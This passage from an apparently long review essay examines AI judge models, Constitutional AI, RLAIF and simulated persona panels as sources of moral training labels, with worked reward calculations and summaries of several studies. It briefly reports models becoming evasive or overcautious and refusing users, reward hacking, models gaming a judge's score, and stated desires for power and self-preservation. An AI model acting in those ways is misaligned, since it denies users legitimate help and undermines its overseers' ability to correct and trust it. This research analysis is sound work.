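where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with. Without this penalty, the model may drift towards strange text that happens to get a high score, which researchers call reward hacking. The setting β, between 0 and 1, determines how heavily the penalty counts.

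For the model that does best on this objective, the odds of giving Reply A rather than Reply B are

> starting odds × e^((1 − β) / β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either reply. If β is 0.5, the exponent equals the reward gap, and the trained model gives Reply A with a probability of 0.65, as often as the judge preferred it. But Lee and colleagues set β to 0.05, which multiplies the gap by 19. The odds of Reply A then rise by a factor of more than 100,000, and the model practically always gives it. Developers normally stop training well before this point, but the calculation shows that reinforcement learning can make a model almost always give a reply that the judge only mildly preferred.

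### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles and called them a constitution. They say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes, and they thought a wider group of people should later rewrite them.

In the first of two training stages, a model answered prompts that paid workers had written to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. For each prompt, the model then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

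In the second stage, a judge model received two replies to each harmful prompt, along with one principle drawn at random from a second set of 16, and chose option (A) or (B). One of the principles was to choose the less harmful reply, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This produced 182,831 labels about harm. Bai and colleagues mixed them with 135,296 human labels about helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both.

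In the fraud example, the words "polite and friendly" would probably favour Reply A, since it gives the colleague a chance to stop. A principle about avoiding illegal conduct might favour Reply B. Drawing principles at random would therefore produce some disagreement between labels. Bai and colleagues found that drawing them at random made the reward model more robust, but the disagreement comes from the wording of the principles, so there's no reason to expect it to match disagreement among people.

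Crowdworkers then chatted with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. Bai and colleagues converted these choices to Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The model trained with AI feedback was more harmless than the models trained only with human feedback, and not much less helpful. It was also almost never evasive, whereas the earlier model, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions.

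Differences in the raters' instructions confound this comparison between a model's judgment and people's. The human labels came from an earlier project, whose raters chose the more harmless reply and so often rewarded evasion. In the final test, Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two harmless replies. The model trained on the older labels had learned to be evasive, which probably accounts for some of its lower score. Raters given the new instructions might also have produced better training labels.

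Too much training also made the new model overly harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or made it add stock phrases of reassurance to most of its answers. When Bai and colleagues reworded the principles to discourage overreaction, its behaviour seemed to improve. A developer can change a written principle in minutes, but changing the standard that human raters apply means collecting new labels. This is one of the strongest practical arguments for AI feedback, and it holds even if a judge model is no more accurate than a person.

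### RLAIF

Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared human and AI feedback more directly. They trained otherwise similar models on labels from each source for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. The judge, PaLM 2 Large, was much bigger than the model in training. Human evaluators then compared the results, with three people rating each of about 2,000 items.

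The table shows how often evaluators preferred one model to another. The starting model had only supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. Both kinds of reinforcement learning made summaries longer, and people tend to prefer longer ones, so Lee and colleagues also estimated the results at equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, equal length |
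| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI feedback preferred to starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback preferred to starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Evaluators liked the two trained models about equally, even though the judge often disagreed with the human labels. With the best prompts, the judge agreed with the human rater on 78% of comparisons for summaries, 69% for helpful replies and 72% for harmless ones. Two human raters agree about as often on summaries (73% to 77%), although the researchers had kept only the pairs on which the human rater was confident. They estimated that a label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a human.

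So a judge can be a good substitute for human labellers without matching every label, provided its mistakes are scattered. Scattered mistakes are more likely in a task like summarising, where most readers want roughly the same things, than in the fraud example, where the judge may consistently prefer one kind of advice.

Training on AI feedback seemed to produce harmless replies more often than training on human feedback. Evaluators rated 88% of replies from the model trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. But they rated each reply only as harmful or harmless, so a model that refused every request would presumably score close to 100%. The gap may exist because the judge model's labels rewarded caution more than human labels did, rather than because they identified harm more accurately.

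The judge for this task had to choose the more harmful of two replies. Its prompt included two worked examples, one about embezzling money and one about infecting a computer with ransomware. In each, one reply gave more help with the crime. These examples offer little guidance on the taxi fares, where neither reply helps anyone commit fraud and the disagreement is about what the user owes to a colleague and to an employer.

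Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model and having the judge rate each new reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Evaluators preferred this method's summaries to the ordinary method's 60% of the time when both used the same small judge. The method also avoids a problem with reward models, which become less reliable as the trained model's replies grow less like those the reward model learned from. However, a human can no longer inspect and correct the labels before training starts.

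A judge model's biases can pass to the model trained on its verdicts, so Lee and colleagues recommend treating labels from trained human experts as the gold standard for high-stakes uses such as medicine, law and employment.

### One general principle or many specific ones

A developer who writes principles for a judge also has to decide how detailed to make them. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a judge could work from little more than the instruction to do what is best for humanity.

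The researchers first built a reward model for five specific traits they considered risky in an AI system, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. The judge used four principles for each trait. They then built a second reward model with nine general principles, all variations on the same idea. One was to choose the reply that would appeal to someone who "deeply loves humanity and has humanity's best interests at heart".

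In tests on questions about such traits, the general principles worked almost as well as the specific ones. The general principles did worst on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the reward model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. The general principles seemed to work only with the largest reward model, with 175 billion parameters.

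The general reward model recognised ordinary harmful replies surprisingly well, although it had no specific training on them. It did better than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harm. However, the test used 500 pairs on which four crowdworkers had all agreed, so it left out the contested cases. A judge could score very well on it while being unable to predict how people divide over reporting a colleague.

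Kundu and colleagues used the general reward model in reinforcement learning, both with and without human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the model trained with these labels about as helpful as one trained on the original constitution, and nearly as harmless. The model trained without them became evasive after about 250 training steps. Both models also tended not to take sides. When asked about welcoming immigrants, the first replied that people should decide such questions, and the second said that it had no opinions on political topics. A user who wanted advice about the taxi fares might get a similar response.

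Kundu and colleagues see a "potentially huge problem" in leaving a model to interpret what is good for humanity. They expect its interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, and to come from its training data in some complex way. The nine principles don't mention small frauds, loyalty to colleagues or the interests of employers, so a judge that uses them to choose between Replies A and B will have to base its choice on something else.

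*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares judge-like models with courts, and the models' training data with precedent. When statutes and earlier cases don't settle a dispute, a human judge has to weigh competing interests. In this analogy, a principle about the good of humanity is like a very vague statute, which leaves most of the decision to precedent. But a court normally publishes its reasons and cites the cases it relied on, while a developer can't easily find out which parts of the training data produced a model's verdict.

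More specific principles reduce this problem but don't remove it. A developer could add a rule that the model should recommend reporting fraud above $500 and having a private conversation about fraud below that amount. The verdict on the taxi fares would then be easy to predict, and anyone who disagreed would know which rule to criticise. But the developer would need many such rules. Some have borrowed principles from existing texts, and Caputo mentions the United Nations Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one source. Principles from such texts carry more public authority than a researcher's own list, but they are usually just as general.

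### Principles, predictions and panels

AI feedback began with choices between pairs of replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers now also use AI feedback to test models and to produce rubric-based rewards, for which a judge scores a reply against a list of criteria. These rewards extend reinforcement learning to areas where a computer can't verify the answers. Moral advice is an obvious candidate, since no program can verify whether the user should report the colleague.

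A judge model that applies a rubric or a constitution isn't a simulated participant. Suppose it is told to choose the reply that better balances honesty towards an employer with fairness to a colleague. If it chooses Reply A, a survey in which most people prefer Reply B doesn't show that it made a mistake. Critics would have to argue that it misapplied the principle or that the principle is bad.

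A developer could instead have the judge predict which reply most American adults would prefer. The judge is then a simulated judge, and a survey can prove its prediction wrong. All the evidence about simulated participants applies to it, including their errors on reworded acts and their charitable reading of motives. The line between predicting people's choices and applying a principle isn't always clear, because the principle about a wise and friendly person also requires the judge to predict what that person would choose. But nobody can survey that imaginary person, so in practice the instruction works as a principle.

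The remaining option is a panel, in which the developer gives the judge model many personas in turn, such as a nurse from Ohio or a retired accountant, and combines their verdicts. If 60 of 100 personas choose Reply A, the label is 0.60. Panels are also simulated judges. They are attractive for moral questions because they seem to represent disagreement instead of a single view.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, combined a panel of this kind with judges that apply written criteria. They wrote 14 personas, including a child, a student, a professor and a CEO, and had a language model score replies as each of them would. Ten judges scored the same replies on qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and harmlessness. They then trained a small model to predict the personas' scores from the ten judges' scores, using 2,000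 items.

In the main experiment, each item had a score from one randomly chosen persona. The best model explained 58% of the variance in these scores, compared with 50% for a plain average of the ten judges. When the researchers used the average score of all 14 personas as the target, a similar model explained about 70%. This figure is higher largely because an average is easier to predict than the individual scores of personas who disagree. Reply A's average is 6 whether all 14 personas give it a 6 or seven give it a 9 and seven give it a 3.

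Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment used no human ratings, so it shows how well some model outputs predict other model outputs, not whether the personas score replies as real students or CEOs would. The harmlessness judge also contributed very little to the predictions, which the researchers call concerning for uses where safety matters. The judge may have contributed little because few replies were harmful, but a developer who trained on a combined score like this one could end up with a reward that barely responds to harm.

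### How compression enlarges the reward

Simulated people usually agree with each other more than real people do, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns this extra agreement into a larger reward. Suppose 60% of people would prefer Reply A and 40% would prefer Reply B. The reward gap that fits their votes best is

> ln(0.60 / 0.40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Now suppose the developer replaces these people with a simulated panel, and 95% of the personas choose Reply A. The gap becomes

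> ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

The panel's majority prefers the same reply as the people's, so a test that counts how often the two agree on the better reply would give the panel a perfect score. But the panel's reward for Reply A is about seven times as large. Under the conversion Kundu and colleagues use, Reply A leads by about 70 Elo points with the people's verdicts and 511 with the panel's. In chess, a player 70 points ahead is a slight favourite, while one 511 points ahead almost always wins.

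The larger gap matters most when a reply has other strengths or weaknesses. Suppose Reply B explains the company's likely procedure more clearly, which adds one point to its score. Reply B then wins by 0.59 points using the people's votes, but Reply A wins by 1.94 using the panel's. Using the panel's votes therefore lets a moral preference that most people hold weakly override a real difference in usefulness.

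Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on AI labels about harm and human labels about helpfulness, so both had to fit on one scale. If the AI labels in such a mixture are more one-sided than human labels would have been, the reward model will give harm more weight relative to helpfulness than people would. The trained model may then refuse or lecture more often than users want, even if the judge correctly picked the less harmful reply in every pair.

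This calculation assumes that the reward model learns from probabilities or from repeated votes on the same pair. Often it has only one vote for each pair. If that vote goes to Reply A, p is 1, and the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets. In practice, the gap stays finite because developers stop training and because similar pairs have different labels. If different people label many similar questions about minor fraud and 60% of them prefer the gentler reply, the reward model can still learn a gap of roughly 0.41. If a simulated judge picks the gentler reply for nearly all of these questions, few labels conflict, and the gap can grow larger.

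Disagreement also disappears if a developer keeps only the majority verdict for each pair. Both the 60% and the 95% become 1, so compression makes no further difference. Some human datasets lose the same information this way, which is a fair point in defence of simulated panels. But a developer with human votes can avoid the loss by keeping the individual votes. This doesn't work with a compressed panel, because its individual votes already misrepresent how much people disagree.

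Scoring replies directly doesn't solve the problem either. If each panel member gives their preferred reply an 8 and the other a 4, a 60% majority for Reply A produces average scores of 6.4 and 5.6, a difference of 0.8 points. A 95% majority produces 7.8 and 4.2, a difference of 3.6 points. The reward difference is four and a half times as large, instead of seven times.

A simulated judge can cause this distortion even when it makes no mistake. If 60% of people prefer Reply A, a judge asked which reply most people prefer may be justifiably 95% confident that it is Reply A. The reward model will then treat 95% as the share of people who prefer Reply A. Bai and colleagues found that their judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, meaning it was usually right when it was confident. But they tested this on pairs with an agreed better reply, so the result doesn't show that the probabilities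 match how people divide when they disagree. A developer who wants the share of people who prefer each reply should have the judge estimate it directly, which also worked better than personas in the Prolific study.

When Bai and colleagues had their judge write out its reasoning before choosing, it usually committed to one option, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Models trained on these overconfident labels gave more extreme replies. The researchers got better results when they raised every probability below 40% to 40% and lowered every probability above 60% to 60%. This limited the reward gap that any single label could imply to ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41.

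For the taxi fares, this limit would happen to give the right answer. But it would give the same 0.41 to a pair where 95% of people agree, such as a choice between reporting the fraud and blackmailing the colleague. A developer with human votes on a sample of pairs could do better by estimating how much to shrink the judge's gaps on average. If the fraud example were typical, the developer would multiply each gap by 0.14, which would reduce 2.94 to 0.41 but leave larger gaps for pairs on which the judge was more certain. But, like subtracting a judge's average error, shrinking its gaps can't change which reply scores higher.

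## What tests of judges and trained models show

Judge models usually pick the reply a person prefers, but they also pick one when the person has no preference. Training a model with moral rewards changes its behavior, even in situations the training didn't cover, but often not in the way the researchers intended. Most studies test either the labels or the trained model, so there is little evidence on how simulated moral labels affect a model trained on them.

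### Labelling harmful acts

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that tests whether an AI agent deceives people, harms them or seeks power to reach its goals. The games contain too many scenes for people to label cheaply, so Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 label the harmful acts. They compared its labels and crowdworkers' labels with an expert standard, and reported that GPT-4's labels were better overall.

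This supports using models for moral labels that depend mostly on what the text says, such as whether a character stole something. A crowdworker who has already labeled dozens of scenes that day may well miss the theft. When the question is whether the theft was justified, comparing the model's answers with experts' would only show whether the model agrees with them.

### Predicting one rater's choice

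Studies of judge models usually compare them with a majority verdict. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could reproduce a particular rater's choices. They recruited 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot replies from a public Anthropic dataset. Of these, 21 judged which reply was more harmless and 21 judged which was more helpful (ten did both). Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task and could answer "prefer A", "neutral" or "prefer B".

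The researchers then gave a judge model between one and eight of an annotator's earlier judgments. Some prompts also included the annotator's spoken explanation of each choice, a log of their clicks, or both. The model predicted whether the annotator would prefer either reply and, if so, which one. Accuracy is the share of 60 new pairs on which the model's answer exactly matched the annotator's.

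| Method of prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice among three answers | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Judge model with no examples | 0.452 | 0.496 |
| PersonaJudge, average of 64 set-ups | 0.480 | 0.510 |
| PersonaJudge, recommended set-up | 0.581 | 0.558 |
| Annotator's own most frequent answer* | 0.502 | 0.464 |
| Majority of three annotators* | 0.798 | 0.767 |

*These two rows cover only pairs with a majority answer. PersonaJudge averaged 0.490 and 0.527 on the same pairs.

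On average, PersonaJudge did not do significantly better than always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer. The recommended set-up, which used eight examples with spoken explanations, did better than average, but it was one of 64 set-ups. After correcting for that many comparisons, He and colleagues found that only three set-ups significantly improved on the plain judge for harmlessness, and none did for helpfulness. The majority answer among three annotators predicted an individual annotator's answers far better than any model did, but the majority included that annotator's own vote, which inflates its accuracy.

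Most of the low accuracy comes from the neutral answers. Annotators chose "neutral" for 44% of the harmlessness pairs and 31% of the helpfulness pairs, while judge models without examples chose it for 0.1% to 4%. A judge that never answers "neutral" can match at most 56% of the harmlessness labels. The plain judge matched 45%, so it must have agreed with the annotator on roughly 80% of the pairs where the annotator had a preference. The same calculation gives about 72% for helpfulness. These figures are similar to the agreement Lee and colleagues found between their judge and human raters, so the judges in this study weren't unusually bad at choosing between replies.

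Neutral answers matter in training because the reward gap should be zero when people have no preference, so the 0.480 figure is relevant even to a developer who forces every rater to choose. A judge that always picks a reply creates a gap that should not exist for nearly half of the harmlessness pairs. Whether this does any harm depends on whether the judge's picks follow a pattern.

PersonaJudge did learn something about individual annotators. He et al. looked separately at the 20% to 23% of judgments where an annotator disagreed with the majority. The model got 37% of these right for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness, only slightly better than the 33% expected from random guessing. More convincingly, when the model also departed from the majority on these pairs, it chose the annotator's answer 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Examples from the annotator being predicted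 also worked slightly better than examples from someone else.

Spoken explanations improved predictions the most, but they took about five times as long to collect as click logs. The click logs often made predictions worse. All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier) are old by 2026 standards, and a newer one might well do better. Annotators who often answered "neutral" or disagreed with others would probably still be harder to predict.

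### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose a share p of people prefer Reply A to Reply B, and a careless labeller records the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the replies say. The share of labels that favour Reply A is then

> p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as the error rate e is below one half, the reply that most people prefer also gets most of the labels. If 70% of people prefer Reply A and 20% of the labels are wrong, Reply A still gets 62% of the labels. The reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49 but keeps the right sign.

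Random error raises the developer's costs, because detecting the same preference takes more labels. In this example, the majority in the labels is 12 points above an even split instead of 20, so detecting it equally reliably takes about 2.8 times as many labels. Random error can also change the trained model's priorities. If labels about morality are noisier than labels about clarity, the reward gaps for morality shrink more, and the model gives moral considerations less weight than people would.

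Shared errors behave differently. Take questions like the one about the colleague's taxi fares, and suppose that people are evenly split between the gentler reply and the stricter one. A judge picks the gentler reply 52.5% of the time. Its bias is so small that a developer who checked a few hundred labels would probably miss it. The reward gap is

> ln(0.525 / 0.475) = 0.10

With the penalty that Lee and colleagues used in reinforcement learning, the best possible model multiplies this gap by 19, which raises the odds of the gentler reply by a factor of e^1.9, or about 6.7. A model that initially gave the two replies equally often would then give the gentler one 87% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same judge wouldn't help, because they would only confirm the 52.5%.

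Chance can produce the same 52.5% if the dataset is small. With 400 labels on questions of this type, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a careless but unbiased labeller could easily be off by that much, and reinforcement learning would amplify the error just as strongly as a bias. Unlike a bias, chance error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 40,000 labels, the standard error is 0.25 points, and a deviation of that size would move the trained model only from 50% to about 55%.

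Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. Sprejer and colleagues trained a small model to predict simulated personas' scores from the scores of ten judges, and deliberately corrupted some of the personas. When 30% of the personas gave randomly altered scores, the predictions still explained more than half of the variance. The predictions suffered more when personas consistently scored too high or too low, and most when personas avoided the ends of the scale. With half of the personas corrupted in either of these ways, the predictions explained less than 40% of the variance.

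The experiment is only a rough guide to moral labels, because Sprejer and colleagues didn't train a language model on the corrupted scores. They also counted some errors that wouldn't matter for preference data. If a rater gives every reply two extra points, they cancel when someone compares two replies. A rater who gives two extra points only to gentle replies would change which reply scores higher, but the researchers didn't test that kind of bias.

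Real judges make both kinds of error. They answer inconsistently when the order of the replies changes, but this error is fairly easy to cancel out. They also favor inaction and interpret motives charitably. These biases are more worrying because different models share them, so adding a second judge from another company would do little to correct them.

### Training on a moral rule

Several researchers have studied what moral rewards do to a model by calculating the reward from a formula instead of using a judge. This makes it easier to tell whether the model learned what the researchers intended.

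Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. One reward, which they call deontological, penalised the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Another, utilitarian reward was the total payoff of both players. They then tested the trained models on four other two-player games.

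The deontological model generalised its rule well. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the situation and did worse in games that require coordination. This isn't surprising, because with the usual payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises the total whatever the other player does. "Maximise the total" and "always cooperate" therefore earn the same reward during training, and the model could learn either. In a coordination game, the two rules can require different moves.

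Tennant and colleagues also found that the trained models behaved differently when the two action labels swapped meanings. The models had apparently learned, in part, to produce a certain label rather than to choose the action it stood for. A model trained on simulated moral verdicts could similarly learn the form of the approved answers along with their content.

The effects of training on some written dilemmas can also carry over to others. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning towards deontological answers raised a model's score for agreement with that theory by 0.450, to 0.657, on dilemmas outside the training distribution. Training towards utilitarian answers had a similar effect, but training towards virtue ethics worked less well. Virtue ethics is concerned with the character an act expresses, so it may be less clear which option it favours.

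### Training on 400 calculated choices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o, one self-interested and one moral, using supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards. Each version learned from 400 worked examples from a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

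They calculated the right choice for each example by maximising

> U = (1 − κ)E + κK

where E is the payoff a player can expect from other people and K is the payoff if the other player followed the same strategy. The K term represents Kant's idea that people should act on rules that everyone could follow. The self-interested agent has a κ of 0, and the moral agent has a κ of 0.5. For E, the researchers assumed that other people cooperate as often as real participants had in an earlier experiment.

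In one example, mutual cooperation pays each player 81 and mutual defection pays each 38. If only one player defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. A player is equally likely to move first or second. If she cooperates when she moves first and always defects when she moves second, E is 51.2 and K is 62, the average of 34 and 90. If she instead returns cooperation when she moves second, E falls slightly to 49.7, but K rises to 81. The self-interested agent defects when it moves second because that gives a higher E. The moral agent returns cooperation because its utility is then 65.3, compared with 56.6 if it defects.

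Lu and colleagues then had both agents and the original GPT-4o play three games, with six sets of payoffs in each. The table compares their choices with those of 112 people. In these versions of the trust and ultimatum games, each player has only two options.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
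| Prisoner's dilemma: returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: sends money | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

Training on the 400 examples made the self-interested agent stop returning cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the original GPT-4o had almost always returned it. Neither agent plays much like a human sample, but the training wasn't meant to make them do so.

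A bigger problem is that the self-interested agent often doesn't act in its own interest. In one prisoner's dilemma, it predicted that about half of other players would return its cooperation. By its predictions, cooperating first would earn it 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50, yet it cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues suggest that their choice of examples caused this. They had included many games where a selfish player should cooperate first, to distinguish the agent from other types. The agent seems to have learned to cooperate first in general.

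Every label in that dataset matched the formula, so checking the labels against it would have found no errors. A developer could introduce a bias in the same way by selecting the pairs on which a simulated judge is most confident, or on which two kinds of persona disagree.

The agents also failed in the ultimatum game. In its most unequal version, the responder could accept 15 points or reject the offer and leave both players with 10. A self-interested responder should accept, and so, according to Lu and colleagues, should a Kantian one. People accepted 81% of the time. The self-interested agent never accepted, and the moral agent accepted in 2% of sessions. The original GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time, so the training moved both agents away from the behaviour their formulas imply.

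The researchers estimated how strongly each player dislikes receiving more than the other player. The weight on this dislike was 0.24 for people, 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for the moral agent. The formula behind the moral agent's training examples sets that weight to zero. Much of GPT-4o's dislike of receiving more apparently remained after training, so developers can't assume that new labels simply replace a model's existing values.

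### From games to cars and prices

Training on a game also changed the agents' answers to questions unrelated to games. Lu and colleagues asked the agents about a self-driving car that must either kill its passengers or drive into a larger group of pedestrians. The questions came from an earlier study in which people approved of cars that save the most lives but preferred to buy ones that protect their passengers.

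All three models called it moral to sacrifice the passenger in every session, compared with 74% to 79% of people. Strangely, the self-interested agent rated this option 100 out of 100 even when it was the passenger. Lu and colleagues note that GPT-4o's existing safety training may explain such answers.

The agents differed more on which car they would buy. The self-interested agent rated its willingness to buy the car that saves the most lives at 87.5 out of 100 when the other passenger was a coworker, but at 20 when the other passenger was a family member. The moral agent's rating was about 66 in both cases. The researchers interpret the drop as self-interest responding to higher stakes. But the agent would die in both cases, so a purely selfish buyer should dislike the car equally. The drop looks more like loyalty to family, which the payoff formula doesn't include.

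With a family member in the car, people's willingness to buy was 46 for the car that protects its passengers and about 27 for the car that saves the most lives. All three models instead preferred the car that saves the most lives.

In a final test, pairs of agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. When the prompt encouraged protecting long-run profit, the moral agents charged the least and the original GPT-4o charged the most, although all of them charged more than competing sellers would in theory. Each pairing had only three runs, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Still, it would be surprising if training on 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma had lowered prices by chance, and the result suggests that economic training data can affect behaviour in settings very different from the original game.

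### Adding a judge's score to the reward

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, directly compared a moral rule with a judge model as sources of reward. He trained three open models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using one of three rewards. The first was the game payoff alone. The second added a reward for moral actions, following Tennant and colleagues. The third replaced this addition with a score from 0 to 4 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to the model's moral reasoning. The score reflected whether the reasoning was sound, followed deontological principles and supported the action, and whether the model was gaming the test.

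Singh then tested the models on 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, an established set of moral questions with fixed answers, and on 30 short scenarios of his own. The scenarios offer four actions, each with a score between 0 and 1 for features such as harm and deception, where lower is better. These are the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 27B:

| Reward in training | ETHICS accuracy | Scenario score |
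| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 78.0% | 0.048 |
| Game payoff | 77.5% | 0.046 |
| Game payoff and moral rule | 66.5% | 0.035 |
| Game payoff and judge's score | 66.5% | 0.032 |

Both moral rewards slightly improved the model's choices in the scenarios but made it considerably worse at the moral questions. Singh checked that the trained models still gave readable answers, so the drop in accuracy came from changed verdicts. Training on the payoff alone had almost no effect on either measure, so the moral part of the reward is the likely cause. A developer who looked only at the scenarios would have considered the training a modest success.

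The result doesn't hold for the smaller models. Gemma 2 9B became slightly more accurate on ETHICS with either moral reward, but its scenario scores got worse. Llama 3.1 8B barely changed on ETHICS and improved slightly on the scenarios. With 30 scenarios scored by a single research group, the small differences in scenario scores could easily be noise.

A larger experiment with the 27B model gives firmer evidence that the content of the reward matters. It used 205 scenarios and repeated the training five times, with hostile instructions added to a quarter of the episodes. When the test contained no hostile instructions, the untrained model scored 0.060. Models trained with random rewards scored about the same, at 0.062 when training included the hostile episodes and 0.058 when it did not. Training with the rule lowered the score to 0.041, and training with the judge lowered it to 0.045. Accuracy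 on ETHICS fell again.

However, it is unclear what the models learned from these rewards. Gemma 2 27B already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so the moral rule rarely had anything to correct. In the larger experiment, the rule gave a positive reward in only 10 of 3,040 attempts. Oddly, this rare signal worked about as well as a judge's score on every attempt. Singh acknowledges that he lacks a control with equally rare rewards without moral content.

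Singh also didn't check the judge against human moral judgments. A model can raise an unchecked judge's score by naming ethical theories, hedging or writing more, without choosing better actions. It can also drift towards the judge's moral views. Singh lists both possibilities, but his experiment can't rule out either one. It therefore shows that a judge's moral score can change a model's behaviour, but not that the change brings the model closer to human moral judgments.

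### How much the judge contributes

A model trained with an AI judge can improve for reasons other than the judge's feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) pointed out that developers often used a weaker model to write the example replies for supervised fine-tuning and a stronger one to judge replies afterwards. Part of the improvement after reinforcement learning could therefore come from switching to a stronger model. When they had the stronger model write the examples, supervised fine-tuning alone did better than existing methods that used AI feedback.

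Their study tested general instruction-following with models that are now old, so it doesn't show how much AI feedback adds today. The underlying problem also applies to moral training. A developer who trains a model on a stronger model's moral verdicts should also try training it on moral advice the stronger model wrote. If both give the same result, the comparisons between replies added nothing. Singh's random rewards test a different explanation, that any further training would have had the same effect.

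### The case for model labels

The most obvious advantage of model labels is their cost. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, a developer can buy about eleven model labels for the price of one human label. The extra labels also reduce random error, which is high in human labels.

In the PersonaJudge study, trained annotators differed from the majority on 20% to 23% of judgments. Some of those differences are real disagreement, which a developer should want to keep, but others must come from haste, tiredness or different readings of the instructions. Tennant and colleagues write that human preference data are expensive and that the raters may not represent the people a model will serve. A few dozen contractors aren't a good sample of the public, so a simulated judge doesn't have to be very accurate to compete with them.

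A judge's consistency can also be an advantage. A bad standard that it applies in every case is easier to trace than a bad habit shared by half of the human raters, and the developer can then rewrite the instruction. But this only helps a developer who compares the judge with people and looks for patterns in the differences.

The strongest argument for using judge models is probably that they spare human raters from harm. People would otherwise have to read the threats, abuse and instructions for violence that a model is trained to refuse, and a judge model can do most of this reading. Models also seem to produce their best labels on comparisons of this kind. People largely agree on them, so neither compression nor a missing "neutral" option matters much.

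These advantages matter less for questions that divide people. Cheaper labels reduce only the errors that vary from one label to the next, and errors on contested questions are more likely to be shared across labels. There is also less need to spare raters distressing material, because a dispute about minor expenses fraud, for example, is unlikely to upset them.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same model once on people's moral verdicts and once on simulated versions of those verdicts. Lee et al. came closest by comparing human and AI labels for harmlessness, but their evaluators only marked replies as harmful or harmless. Tennant et al. and Lu et al. used formulas instead of human verdicts. Singh used a judge but had no human labels to compare it with. PersonaJudge has the human labels, but He et al. didn't train a model on its predictions.

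The experiment would not be especially difficult. A developer could collect several human votes on each of a few thousand pairs of replies to contested moral questions, with "neutral" as an option, and have a simulated judge predict those votes. The developer would then train two copies of one model in the same way, one on the human votes and the other on the judge's predictions. Finally, people who hadn't voted would compare the two models' replies to new questions.

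Training a third copy would help separate the effect of the pattern of the errors from the effect of their number. If the simulated labels differed from the human ones on 25% of pairs, the developer could change a random 25% of the human labels and train the third copy on those. It would learn from as many wrong labels as the copy with the simulated judge, but the errors would have no pattern. If the third copy gave about the same advice as the one trained on the original human labels, while the copy with the simulated judge had become noticeably gentler or more passive, the developer would know that the pattern of the errors had caused the change.

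## Whether a moral judge should imitate people

When a judge model disagrees with people, it is making an error only if the developer wants it to match them. Some developers and philosophers do want that. Others want a judge that reasons well, even when good reasoning leads to a different verdict from the average person's. Still others hold that the people a model affects must take part in shaping it, and that even a perfect prediction of their answers can't replace their participation.

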